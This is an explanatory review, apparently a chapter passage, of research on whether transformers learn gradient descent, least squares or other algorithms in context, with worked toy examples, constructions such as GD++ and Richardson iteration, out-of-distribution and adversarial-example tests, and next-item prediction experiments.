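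von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave explicit weight matrices that do this. They put each x and its y together in one token. The key and query matrices copy x and ignore y, the value matrix computes the error, and a final matrix multiplies by the learning rate.

The layer never has to store an updated W. After the step, the error on example i is

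yᵢ − (W + ΔW)xᵢ = (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ) − Wxᵢ

This is also the error that the old W would give if the target were yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ. Changing the weights is therefore equivalent to keeping them and subtracting the change in prediction, ΔWxᵢ, from each target. This suits a transformer well, because each layer adds something to every token's activations.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x. Start from W = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and let the query be 3. In terms of weights, the step gives

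W = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

so the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer reaches the same answer without W:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

The layer also changes the targets in the example tokens from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the remaining errors. A second layer of the same kind uses these errors as its values and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5. A second gradient step would give the same prediction by raising W to 1.5. More layers would bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

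### What a single trained layer learned

This construction shows only that a layer can take a gradient step. To find out whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer from small random weights on problems with ten inputs and ten noiseless examples. They compared it with a hand-built layer whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 problems.

The two layers had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. The researchers also compared the derivatives of the two predictions with respect to the query input. For a linear model this derivative is W, so the comparison shows whether both layers fitted the same model to the examples. The cosine similarity was close to 1, so the two derivatives pointed in almost the same direction.

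Two different procedures could produce the same predictions, so the weights were compared as well. The trained matrices matched the hand-built ones after a simple rescaling that doesn't change what the layer computes. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss as either.

The match also held when the inputs or the true weights were larger than in training. The trained layer's loss rose just as gradient descent's did. The researchers then applied the layer 50 times in a row, although it had been trained for a single use, and reduced each update to 75% of its size. The loss fell steadily and again matched that of gradient descent. The match was poor when training cycled through a very small fixed set of problems, but almost perfect with a few thousand.

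### How much was left for training to find

One objection is that the architecture nearly guaranteed this result. Without a softmax, and with only one layer, the useful part of the output has to take the form

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · M x_q)

where M is a matrix that training sets. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, M has no reason to favour any of them, so the best M is just a number times the identity matrix. That number is a learning rate. Training had to remove the unhelpful terms and find a good learning rate, but no better algorithm was available to it.

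Mathematical proofs support this view. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves the result in its title for one layer of linear self-attention. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses the training process and describes how the layer behaves at the global minimum of its training loss. These proofs make the experimental finding more certain but less surprising, because they explain why one step of gradient descent appears in this architecture. They give little reason to expect it in a network that can do something better.

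A single layer can be described equally correctly without mentioning gradients. Starting from W = 0, its prediction is a sum of the example targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it describes only one layer. In a deeper network, later layers work on the errors left by earlier ones, as in the example above, and this is much more distinctive of an iterative optimiser.

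If the layer is described as doing gradient descent, its inner objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt. The outer loop scored only the prediction for the query, so the two objectives differ, although reducing the first usually helps reduce the second. Nobody programmed the inner objective into the trained layer, and the layer computes the gradient step without computing the objective's value. This raises the question of whether the objective is explicitly represented, as it did for the network that halves a number and adds 1.5.

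### Deeper networks and GD++

With more layers, the trained networks stopped matching plain gradient descent. von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same linear layer twice, and it did better than two gradient steps with the best learning rate. To explain the difference, they proposed a modified algorithm, GD++, in which every layer changes the inputs as well as the targets:

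x ← x − γ (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ) x

The matrix in brackets measures how much the examples vary in each direction. The update shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, and γ controls how much they shrink.

Suppose the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and to 1 in another. A gradient step with learning rate η leaves a fraction 1 − 4η of the error in the first direction and 1 − η in the second. With η = 0.25, the step removes all the error in the first direction but leaves 75% in the second. With γ = 0.1, GD++ shrinks the inputs by 40% in the first direction and by 10% in the second, so the sums become 1.44 and 0.81. The next step can then use a learning rate of 1/1.44, or about 0.69, which removes all the error in the first direction and leaves 44% in the second. This is a form of preconditioning because it makes progress more even across directions.

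GD++ matched the two-step network almost perfectly, in both its loss and the models it fitted, and averaging the weights still worked. For a network with five separate layers, the researchers had to tune η and γ for each layer. GD++ then matched the network's behaviour closely, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The match was also looser on problems far from the training range.

GD++ can be criticised as fitted to the results, because the researchers introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to match the deeper networks, and its extra parameters make a good match easier to get. It is also fair to say that a cosine similarity clearly below 1 means a different algorithm, so the deeper networks were not doing plain gradient descent.

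There are two good replies to the first criticism. GD++ needs only two numbers per layer, far fewer than the layer has weights. And for the networks that repeat one layer, the researchers could read γ from the trained weights. It fell from 0.179 with 10 examples per prompt to 0.029 with 100. These values were close to, but slightly below, the ones their analysis predicted would make progress most even. One wouldn't expect a flexible curve fit to agree this closely with a separate calculation.

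GD++ appears in networks with two layers but not in those with one because, under its formula, only a later layer can use the changed inputs. The evidence for GD++ is strong for the repeated layer. It is weaker for five separate layers, where it is mainly that GD++ with ten fitted numbers matches the network's behaviour.

### Adding the missing parts of a transformer

These networks lacked several components of standard transformers. Adding one of them, the softmax, made the match with gradient descent worse. When the scores s are small, the softmax weights are roughly proportional to 1 + s instead of s, so even examples with no similarity to the query contribute. With softmax, one layer with a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) did not reach a loss as low as that of a gradient step.

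Two heads can largely cancel the unwanted term, because (1 + s) − (1 − s) = 2s. Von Oswald and colleagues found nearly this arrangement in a trained two-head layer, where the unwanted entries almost cancelled when the heads' matrices were combined. The second head greatly reduced the performance gap between the layer and a gradient step, but the gradient step was still better, and the fitted models did not match as precisely as with linear attention. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations to a standard range, also reduced performance and similarity.

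The other main component of a transformer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. It can convert inputs into features that a linear model can use to describe a curve. The researchers tested this on sine waves with random height and phase, giving ten points from each. They trained both the MLP and the attention layer in one network. In a second network, they trained only the MLP and fixed the attention layer to take a gradient step. The two networks started from nearly the same curve and adjusted it in similar ways. This is some evidence that the first network also learned to take a gradient step, but the MLPs were trained separately, and similar curves are weaker evidence than matching weights.

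Putting x and y in the same token is also artificial, because a language model reads its input one piece at a time. When x and y came in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step. Shortly before its loss dropped to that level, each token's activations after the first layer began to depend on the next token. The first layer probably copied each y into the token holding its x, leaving the second layer to take the step. This worked only with a softmax in the first layer, so softmax may be needed to prepare the data for gradient steps, even though it makes those steps less exact.

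von Oswald and colleagues called the trained networks mesa-optimisers, and proposed that in-context learning in transformers generally works by gradient descent on a loss built from the context. They also expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Least squares, ridge regression and depth

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied standard transformers on the same kind of problem. They also constructed weights by hand, first for a gradient step on a single example and then for an update towards the exact solution. The first construction needs several layers to do what a single linear attention layer can do. They compared the predictions of trained networks with those of textbook methods, but didn't check whether training produces the weights of the first construction.

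For the toy problem, least squares divides the sum of the products xy, which is 10, by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5. This gives W = 2 and a prediction of 6. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ to the denominator, which keeps the weights small:

W = 10 / (5 + λ)

With λ = 1, W is 1.67 and the prediction is 5. This is less accurate here, but if the targets contain noise, shrinking W a little improves predictions. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights. With that λ, ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer, which averages the predictions from all possible weights in proportion to their probability given the examples.

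On noiseless problems with eight inputs, a 16-layer transformer's predictions agreed closely with least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Least squares by convention picks the smallest, and the transformer's predictions agreed with that one. When the researchers added noise, the predictions best matched ridge regression with the Bayesian λ at every noise level they tried.

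Transformers of different depths can behave like different algorithms, even when they train on the same data. A one-layer network was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not good. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

To look for intermediate steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the activations. The probes could recover the sum of the products xy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12, the order in which one would compute them. However, probes with a hidden layer worked better than linear ones, and their results are less convincing because they can do some calculation themselves. As a control, the researchers trained a network on problems that always had the same weights, so it didn't need to infer them from the examples. Probes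 did significantly worse on that network.

None of this establishes how the deeper transformers reach the least-squares answer. Gradient descent from W = 0 also ends there if it runs for long enough, and several other methods arrive much sooner. Newton's method is one of them. In the version relevant here, it keeps an estimate A of 1/5, the number by which the sum of the products has to be multiplied, and repeatedly improves it:

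A ← 2A − 5A²

For the query 3, the correct answer is 6. The model predicts A × 10 × 3, with A starting at 0.1. The table compares this prediction with the one from gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step, whereas the error under Newton's method soon shrinks much faster. A network whose predictions improve from layer to layer as fast as those of Newton's method is probably doing more than plain gradient descent. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cites studies suggesting that trained transformers imitate iterative methods such as gradient descent and Newton's method, but says it is unclear whether findings from simplified networks apply to standard transformers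 trained from start to finish. GD++ goes somewhat beyond gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its change to the inputs resembles a crude approximation of the matrix inverse needed for the exact solution.

Transformers are also less precise than textbook methods. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the squared error of transformers stops falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The networks even had trouble learning to multiply pairs of numbers precisely. An imprecise network could still be following a known algorithm approximately, much as the LSTM of Kirsch and Schmidhuber approximated backpropagation. But a claim that a transformer "implements" least squares can only mean that it does so approximately.

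### Prompts unlike the training data

A general algorithm should keep working when the data change, so several groups have tested trained transformers on unfamiliar prompts. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a transformer on problems whose 20-dimensional input vectors all lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on vectors at right angles to that subspace.

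Least squares treats all directions alike, so this change does not affect it. The transformer did well in the familiar half and badly in the other, and its error rose gradually as the researchers mixed in more of the unfamiliar half. Restricting the true weights instead of the inputs had a very similar effect. Even on familiar prompts, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate once there were enough examples to determine the answer.

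Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these networks generalise. This is convincing for the textbook versions, but a learned form of preconditioned gradient descent could fail in the same way. In a linear attention layer, training can adjust M only in directions that the training inputs occupy, and nothing makes M useful in other directions. The layer could then take a good gradient step on every training prompt and a useless one on inputs from the other half. This is only a possible explanation, since the transformers in the experiment were not linear. The researchers did rule out a simpler explanation, that the network runs least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignores the rest.

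Other changes need similar care. Suppose someone doubles every input and target in the toy problem, so that the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the query is 6 and the correct answer is 12. One step with the same learning rate of 0.1 now predicts

0.1 × (4 × 2 × 6 + 8 × 4 × 6) = 24

which is twice the right answer, whereas the original prediction was half of it. A failure on larger inputs is therefore evidence against least squares but not against a gradient step with a fixed learning rate. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* likewise finds that the one-layer linear model copes with some changes to the task or the query, but not with a change in the distribution of the example inputs.

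Scaling up the targets is a better test. If every target doubles, the predictions of both least squares and gradient descent from W = 0 also double, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. The linear layer of 2022 behaved like gradient descent when researchers scaled up the true weights, and therefore the targets. But *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that standard transformers can do well on familiar data but fail sharply when the scale of the targets changes, in settings where classical methods generalise exactly. This failure is inconsistent with gradient descent on a linear model.

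*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found that training on more varied problems can move a transformer from a specialised solution to a general one. In other work that the paper discusses, transformers failed when the true weight vectors in the test were at right angles to those in training. Success may therefore depend on how the test problems differ from the training problems, as well as on how varied the training problems are.

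A Bayesian account explains much of this pattern. On this view, a trained transformer approximates the best prediction given the examples and the range of problems it saw in training. It would match ridge regression on noisy data, as Akyürek and colleagues found, and would not be expected to work on problems that could not have occurred in training. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) takes this approach and proves that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard regression problems can adapt to the difficulty of a new problem and tolerate certain changes in distribution. The Bayesian account predicts the network's answer but not how the network calculates it, so it is compatible with gradient steps inside the network but does not require them.

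### Attacks as a test of the algorithm

If two systems use the same algorithm, an input designed to mislead one should mislead the other in the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) used this idea to compare trained transformers with textbook methods. They changed one or more examples in a prompt to force a particular wrong prediction.

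One step of gradient descent is easy to attack. In the toy problem, an attacker who wants a prediction of 30 can replace the first target, 2, with 92:

0.1 × (92 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 30

The same false example would make two gradient steps predict 45 and least squares predict 60. All three methods are badly wrong, but only one gives the answer the attacker wanted. Checking for that exact answer is therefore a better test of the algorithm than checking whether the error went up.

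The researchers proved that changing a single example can force a one-layer linear transformer to make any prediction. Attacks calculated from the formula for one gradient step also worked almost perfectly on layers the researchers had trained in the ordinary way. At every depth tested, the same attacks increased the error of standard transformers with the GPT-2 architecture but did not produce the intended predictions.

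These transformers are therefore very unlikely to be taking one gradient step, though the result doesn't exclude many steps or a preconditioned method. Akyürek and colleagues had already cast doubt on a single step by finding that even a one-layer standard transformer matched it poorly. The researchers also tested least squares, whose solution all these methods would reach if they ran long enough. As the attacks aimed for predictions further from the correct one, the predictions of transformers and least squares diverged. The gap was considerably larger for attacks designed against the transformers, so the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

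When two networks had three or six layers and differed only in their random starting weights, an attack on one usually worked on the other. With more layers, attacks transferred less and less well, although the networks performed similarly on ordinary prompts. If larger transformers learn different procedures from the same data, researchers can't analyse one and assume the rest work the same way.

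Anwar and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because their test compares behaviour on unusual inputs and doesn't examine the mechanism. The networks might be running the same algorithm with different numerical details, since iterative methods can respond differently to extreme inputs just because their step sizes differ.

They also showed that training eight-layer transformers on prompts with three misleading examples made them significantly more robust to prompts with seven. Least squares lacks this robustness, because its prediction always changes in proportion to any change in a target. A transformer that resists these attacks must therefore be using a different procedure, at least on the prompts where it resists them.

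### Where the question stood in 2026

In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether standard transformers learn gradient descent through training, even on linear problems. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes the experimental evidence as unclear. It points out that researchers have concentrated on gradient descent partly because attention naturally multiplies numbers, and gradient steps need only multiplication and addition. The exact solution also needs division, such as the 10/5 in the toy problem.

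The paper shows how a small transformer can use layer normalisation to calculate the exact answer. The output of a trained transformer did not fully agree with this construction either, so it had evidently learned some additional mechanism. The paper leaves a detailed comparison with gradient descent to later work. In November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gave an exact construction for masked attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Like the gradient construction of 2022, these constructions establish what a transformer can compute, but not whether training produces that computation.

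The theory is much stronger for purely linear networks. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that a linear transformer with several layers performs preconditioned gradient descent if certain entries of its weight matrices are zero. This result puts GD++ in a more general setting, and it means that preconditioned gradient descent describes the linear results better than gradient descent alone.

Other work has used prompts whose examples are not all relevant and independent of each other. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers examples of a linear function, followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more linear examples came first, the worse the later quadratic predictions were, and extra quadratic examples helped less and less. This isn't evidence against an inner optimiser, because outdated examples would also harm a method that fits one model to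 the whole prompt. It does suggest that the networks had not learned to discard data when the task changes, which they never had to do in training because no training prompt switched tasks. Networks that trained first on one type of function and then on the other recovered fastest when the test ended with the second type, and those that trained on both in random order were the least robust.

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied prompts whose examples resemble their neighbours, as happens in most real sequences. When the query is independent of the examples, a linear attention model performs as if the prompt were shorter. The effective number of examples is

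n × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

where n is the actual number, ρ is the variance of the noise, and k measures how strongly the examples are correlated, starting from 1 when they are independent. With 40 examples, k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the prompt is worth only 24 independent examples.

Predictions improved when the query also resembled the examples just before it, modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention, which can concentrate on the few most informative examples. On correlated data, softmax lets a transformer use information that linear attention mostly misses, although it looked like a defect when the standard was one exact gradient step on independent data.

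## Transformers trained only to predict the next item

A regression prompt helps a transformer a lot because it is already a dataset of inputs paired with their correct answers. Language models instead learn to predict each token in a stream of text from the ones before it, and nothing in the stream marks one piece as an input and another as its answer.

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised in 2024), von Oswald and colleagues looked for gradient-based learning in transformers trained only to predict the next item. This is a stronger test than regression because the network must assemble its own examples before it can learn from them. The test is still artificial because the team designed the sequences so that a network could predict them well only by learning something new from each.

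### Sequences with new dynamics

Each sequence comes from a hidden state h, a list of numbers that changes from step to step. The network sees only the observations s:

hₜ₊₁ = W f(hₜ) + noise

sₜ = C hₜ + noise

W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. In the simplest version, f and C leave their inputs unchanged, so apart from noise each item is W times the one before. In the partly observed version, C mixes 15 hidden numbers into 5 visible ones. In the nonlinear version, f is a small neural network that stays the same across sequences.

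The program draws a new W for every sequence, and a new C where the state is partly hidden, so the network can't store the dynamics in its trained weights. The outer loop minimises the squared error of the network's predictions, summed over all positions in the sequence.

As a control, the team also trained networks on sequences that all shared one W. These networks showed no sign of an inner optimiser. Even one layer predicted far better than a gradient step could, and did so from early in the sequence, evidently because its weights already contained W. Next-item training therefore produces an inner learning procedure only if the data also make memorising useless.

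### Pairing neighbours

To learn W from the sequence so far, a network can treat every item as an input and the next item as its target. At position t this gives the least-squares problem

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where i runs from 1 to t − 1 and Φ is the estimate of W. Take the sequence 4, 2, 1, in which every number is half the one before. The training pairs are (4, 2) and (2, 1), the query is 1, and the correct prediction is 0.5. Each new item adds a pair, so every position has a slightly different objective.

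Linear attention can take a gradient step on this problem only if input and target sit in the same token, which they don't in an ordinary sequence. The team found that the first layer of trained softmax transformers combines the two in one token, which the paper calls token binding. The layer's attention heads concentrated on the current token and the one before it, regardless of the data. Linear probes could read both items from the layer's output, which was also highly sensitive to changes in either of them.

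When a sequence is only partly observed, pairs of consecutive items aren't enough, because 5 visible numbers don't determine the 15 numbers in the hidden state. Without noise, three consecutive observations are enough. The least-squares problem then has to link one block of recent items to the next, and the trained networks copied several past items into each token. Networks with more room in their activations copied them more clearly. In the nonlinear case, the early MLPs computed features resembling those of f before binding took place.

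### A gradient step and a way to improve it

The theory consists of two constructions. Proposition 1 assumes tokens with three parts, (Φ₀sₜ, sₜ, sₜ₋₁), where Φ₀ is a starting guess for W. It gives weights with which one layer of linear self-attention changes the first part to

(Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀)) sₜ

which is the prediction for the next item after one gradient step. The derivation is the same as for regression, with neighbouring items in place of labelled examples. In the toy sequence, starting from Φ₀ = 0 with η = 0.04, the layer predicts 0.04 × (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) × 1 = 0.4.

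Proposition 2 uses more layers to approach the exact solution of the problem with a small penalty on the size of Φ, which is ridge regression. That solution predicts

ŝₜ₊₁ = (Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ) Hₜ sₜ, with Hₜ = (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

A gradient step from zero has the same form, except that the single number η stands where the matrix Hₜ should be. If earlier layers replace the query sₜ with Hₜsₜ, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives the exact answer. Hₜ is therefore a preconditioner. Attention has no direct way to invert a matrix, but it can approach u = Hₜsₜ by repeating

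u ← u + α (sₜ − (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ) u)

This is Richardson iteration, an old method for solving linear equations, and each round needs only the sums and products that a linear attention layer computes. The squared inputs in the toy sequence add up to 20, so if we leave out the penalty, u should approach 1/20, or 0.05. With α = 0.04, u starts at 0 and three rounds take it to 0.04, 0.048 and 0.0496. The final step multiplies u by 10, the sum of the products, so the predictions are 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496.

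Repeated gradient steps on Φ with a learning rate of 0.04 would give exactly these predictions, but changing only the query has two advantages. First, each token in a next-item transformer receives information only from earlier ones, so different tokens would have different estimates of W, and their remaining errors would no longer combine into one gradient step. Changing only the query avoids this problem. Second, it is faster, since the team's preferred variant, Chebyshev iteration, needs fewer layers because it changes α from round to round and adds a momentum-like term.

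### What the linear networks learned

The team began with networks made only of linear attention and gave them tokens that already contained each item and its predecessor. After training, a single layer had the same test loss as one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its weights had the pattern given in Proposition 1. The match was nearly perfect when the comparison included a learned starting guess Φ₀. A fainter pattern in the weights corresponded to a slightly different objective from the one the researchers had written down. The layer also matched a gradient step when W shrank the state over time instead of rotating it.

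Six-layer networks were harder to interpret. Their weight matrices consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the researchers replaced each block with a single number, its average multiple. This reduced each attention head from 3,200 numbers to 16. The compressed network had almost the same loss as the original, as did a network with weights halfway between the two.

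Compression on this scale shows that the learned procedure is simple, but it doesn't show what the procedure is. The researchers could not match the 16-number formula exactly to Proposition 2, so they used one set of probes to look for the next item in each layer's activations and another to look for the preconditioned query Hₜsₜ. Both sets did better in deeper layers and with longer contexts.

The next-item probe is weak evidence, because it would improve in any network that approaches its answer gradually. The probe for Hₜsₜ is more informative, because the training loss does not include Hₜsₜ and a network has little reason to compute it unless it is solving something like this least-squares problem. In the networks trained with a single fixed W, this probe worked poorly and barely improved with depth. But the team did not report changing the activations along the probe's directions, and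 as the Sokoban agents show, a quantity that a probe can read may have little influence on the output.

The researchers also found that a network with k linear layers had almost exactly the same loss as k steps of Proposition 2. They had tuned the step sizes in Proposition 2 to make its predictions as good as possible, without reference to the network. This answers part of the earlier objection to GD++, but the network could still be using a different procedure that predicts equally well.

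### Standard transformers

Real transformers have softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation, and receive one item per token. On the linear sequences, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell with context length in almost the same way as the errors from three and seven steps of Proposition 2. The seven steps are six rounds of preconditioning and a final gradient step. Both kinds of probe again improved with depth.

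The comparison algorithm needed extra inputs for the other two types of sequence. The researchers gave it blocks of past items for the partly observed systems and the true features f for the nonlinear ones. With these inputs, it described the seven-layer transformers accurately. A linear model cannot predict the nonlinear sequences well without the features, so finding suitable features was as important for the transformer as fitting a linear model to them.

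Softmax had disrupted the match with gradient descent in the regression experiments. To see how much it mattered here, the team trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer, then replaced that layer with it. From the second layer on, the swap hardly changed the loss, provided that the items had enough dimensions. The linear layer was a poor substitute for the first layer, as one would expect if the first layer copies tokens exactly. Training apparently produced weights that keep the later softmax layers in a nearly linear range. The replacements had to match the softmax layers only on sequences like those in training, so the result doesn't show how the softmax layers behave on unusual sequences.

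The best network in these comparisons had just two layers, a softmax layer followed by a mesa-layer that engineers designed to solve the least-squares problem exactly.

### Least squares or nearest match

There was already another explanation of in-context learning. An induction head is a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier token like the current one and predicts whatever came after it. Its first layer does the same token binding that the gradient step needs, so finding that layer in a network doesn't distinguish the two explanations. They differ in what happens next. An induction head predicts

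ŝₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ softmax(β sᵢ · sₜ) sᵢ₊₁

with β so large that nearly all the weight falls on the best match. Suppose that the items are arrows of equal length, each turned 40 degrees from the one before, and that the sequence so far points at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The earlier arrow that best matches the one at 80 is the one at 40, and the arrow at 80 came after it, so the nearest-match prediction is 80 degrees. Least squares finds the rule and predicts 120, a direction that has not appeared before.

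The difference grows with the number of dimensions. In many dimensions, a new item is rarely close to any earlier one, and the context needed to find a good match grows exponentially with the dimension. Least squares needs only about as many pairs as there are dimensions. The team compared the two methods with the context length set to four times the dimension, using the best β for the softmax method. The softmax method's error per dimension increased as the dimension rose, while the error per dimension of least squares hardly changed.

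That comparison involves two algorithms and no trained network. The layer-swapping experiment is the evidence that the transformers use something closer to least squares, because retrieving a single match needs a strongly nonlinear softmax and the later layers were almost linear. But the sequences also favoured least squares. A linear rule produced them, and their items were lists of real numbers that rarely repeat. In text, words and phrases recur exactly, and copying what followed them last time is often a good prediction.

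### Reusing the learned procedure

If a transformer has learned a general way to fit linear models, it should be able to fit one to a kind of data it wasn't trained on. The researchers gave their trained transformers ordinary regression prompts without changing any weights. In these prompts, each input x was followed by its answer y = Wx and then by a new, unrelated input. The error fell as examples accumulated, so the procedure carried over, but the error stayed clearly above what proper regression would achieve.

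The cause was token binding. The first layer pairs every item with the next one, so it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but also pairs y₁ with x₂. With n examples, this adds n − 1 false pairs.

Suppose that the rule is y = −x, the first example is (1, −1) and the second input is 4. The network should predict −4. From the true pair alone, least squares would find the correct multiplier, −1. With the false pair (−1, 4) included, it finds

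(1 × (−1) + (−1) × 4) / (1² + (−1)²) = −2.5

and predicts −10. This is an error of 6, when a network that had learned nothing and predicted 0 would be off by only 4. A single example can thus be worse than none. In the experiments, the error did rise briefly before it started to fall.

More examples help because the products from the false pairs tend to cancel out, but those pairs still add to the sum of squares in the denominator. If the inputs are independent with zero mean and W preserves their length, plain least squares on the mixed data gives an estimate near W/2, however many examples there are.

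To check the explanation, the team ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs and got a similar error curve, including the early rise. This is some of the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the hypothesis explains a specific mistake that a good regression method would not make. It also means that the inner objective, predicting every item from the one before, persisted on a task where it was wrong.

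The researchers reduced the problem by training two small additions to the prompt while keeping the transformer's own weights fixed. A single extra token between the examples improved the predictions considerably, and adding a 20-token prefix helped further with the first few examples. The transformers could also learn a second regression task after a first one in the same prompt. Large language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error. The researchers suggest false pairs as one possible cause, but they analysed the effect only in transformers trained on these artificial sequences and in the least-squares comparison.

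### When training finds a gradient step

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, and experiments show that training found them in certain cases. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training must find them under certain conditions, for one layer of linear attention. The sequences follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ without noise. W is diagonal, so each coordinate evolves separately, and its diagonal entries are complex numbers of size 1, which change a coordinate's phase but not its size. The proof also assumes that the tokens already contain neighbouring items and that the weights start from a simple diagonal pattern.

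The result of training depends on how the program draws the first item. If the item's coordinates are independent draws from one distribution with zero mean and finite moments, such as a normal distribution, training converges to a transformer that performs exactly one gradient step on the least-squares problem.

If the first item is always a list of ones, the transformer generally does not learn plain gradient descent. In simulations, the weight matrices kept a strong diagonal but also gained nonzero off-diagonal entries, which corresponds to a form of preconditioned gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues could restore the plain gradient step by holding the off-diagonal weights fixed. A seemingly minor feature of the data can therefore determine which algorithm the transformer learns.

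They also proved that finding a gradient step is no guarantee of good predictions. With normally distributed first items and long sequences, the trained layer's predictions are on average only a fifth of the correct values. To see why, consider a coordinate whose initial size is r. It keeps that size throughout the sequence, and one gradient step predicts its next value as

η r² × (the correct value)

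The prediction is right only if η = 1/r², but the layer has to use the same η for every sequence. Large coordinates dominate the squared error, so training settles on a small η. If the coordinates start with variance 1, η is the average of r⁴ divided by the average of r⁶, or 3/15. The layer then predicts 20% of the correct value for a coordinate of size 1, 80% for size 2, and 180% for size 3. Because r² averages 1, the average across coordinates is 20%. The layer succeeds if every nonzero coordinate has the same size, for example when each sequence starts with a single entry of c or −c and zeros elsewhere. Common distributions such as the normal and the Poisson don't have this property.

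Zheng and colleagues contrast this with regression prompts, where one gradient step does well given enough normally distributed inputs. Each of those inputs is drawn independently, so their squares average out to the same value in every prompt. In a noiseless sequence, the sizes of the inputs persist, so a longer context cannot average them out.

The difficulty remains when noise is added. In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied xₜ = Wxₜ₋₁ + noise, with a W that shrinks the state. They proved that for a broad class of single-layer linear transformers, the error stays above a fixed minimum however long the context is. An example in which the state is a single number and W is a number w suggests why. If the noise has variance 1, the state settles at a variance of 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 for w = 0.5 and 5.26 for w = 0.9.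 The best learning rate is the inverse of this variance, so it depends on w, which the layer has to learn from the context.

Adding layers solves the problem in principle. Cole and colleagues constructed a linear transformer that approximates least squares by Richardson iteration, much as in Proposition 2. Its error falls roughly in proportion to log(T)/T for a context of length T, and the number of layers needs to grow only with log(T). The proof doesn't cover training, but it explains why a deeper network would benefit from preconditioning, and the 2023 probes found signs of preconditioning in deeper networks.

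### Other data, other procedures

Later work on similar sequences has found both least squares and quite different methods. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports on a transformer trained on sequences from linear systems. During training, the model's errors early in a sequence slowly approached those of the pseudoinverse predictor, which is the least-squares solution, but its ability to do associative recall emerged suddenly. One network can evidently acquire a fitting procedure and a retrieval procedure at different rates.

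In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small two-layer transformers, each on a single dynamical system, and tested each on a different system. They recorded only one variable and sorted its values into bins, so each transformer received a sequence of discrete symbols, as a language model does. The transformers forecast unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines did, but a transformer's forecasts were worse when the new system was less like the one it was trained on.

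Bao and colleagues propose that the network groups recent symbols into short patterns, then uses the context to estimate how often each pattern leads to each next symbol. This explanation does not involve gradient steps. In the physics of dynamical systems, a table of such transition rates approximates a transfer operator. Using several past values in place of the unseen variables is called delay embedding, and it resembles the copying that von Oswald's team found in partly observed systems.

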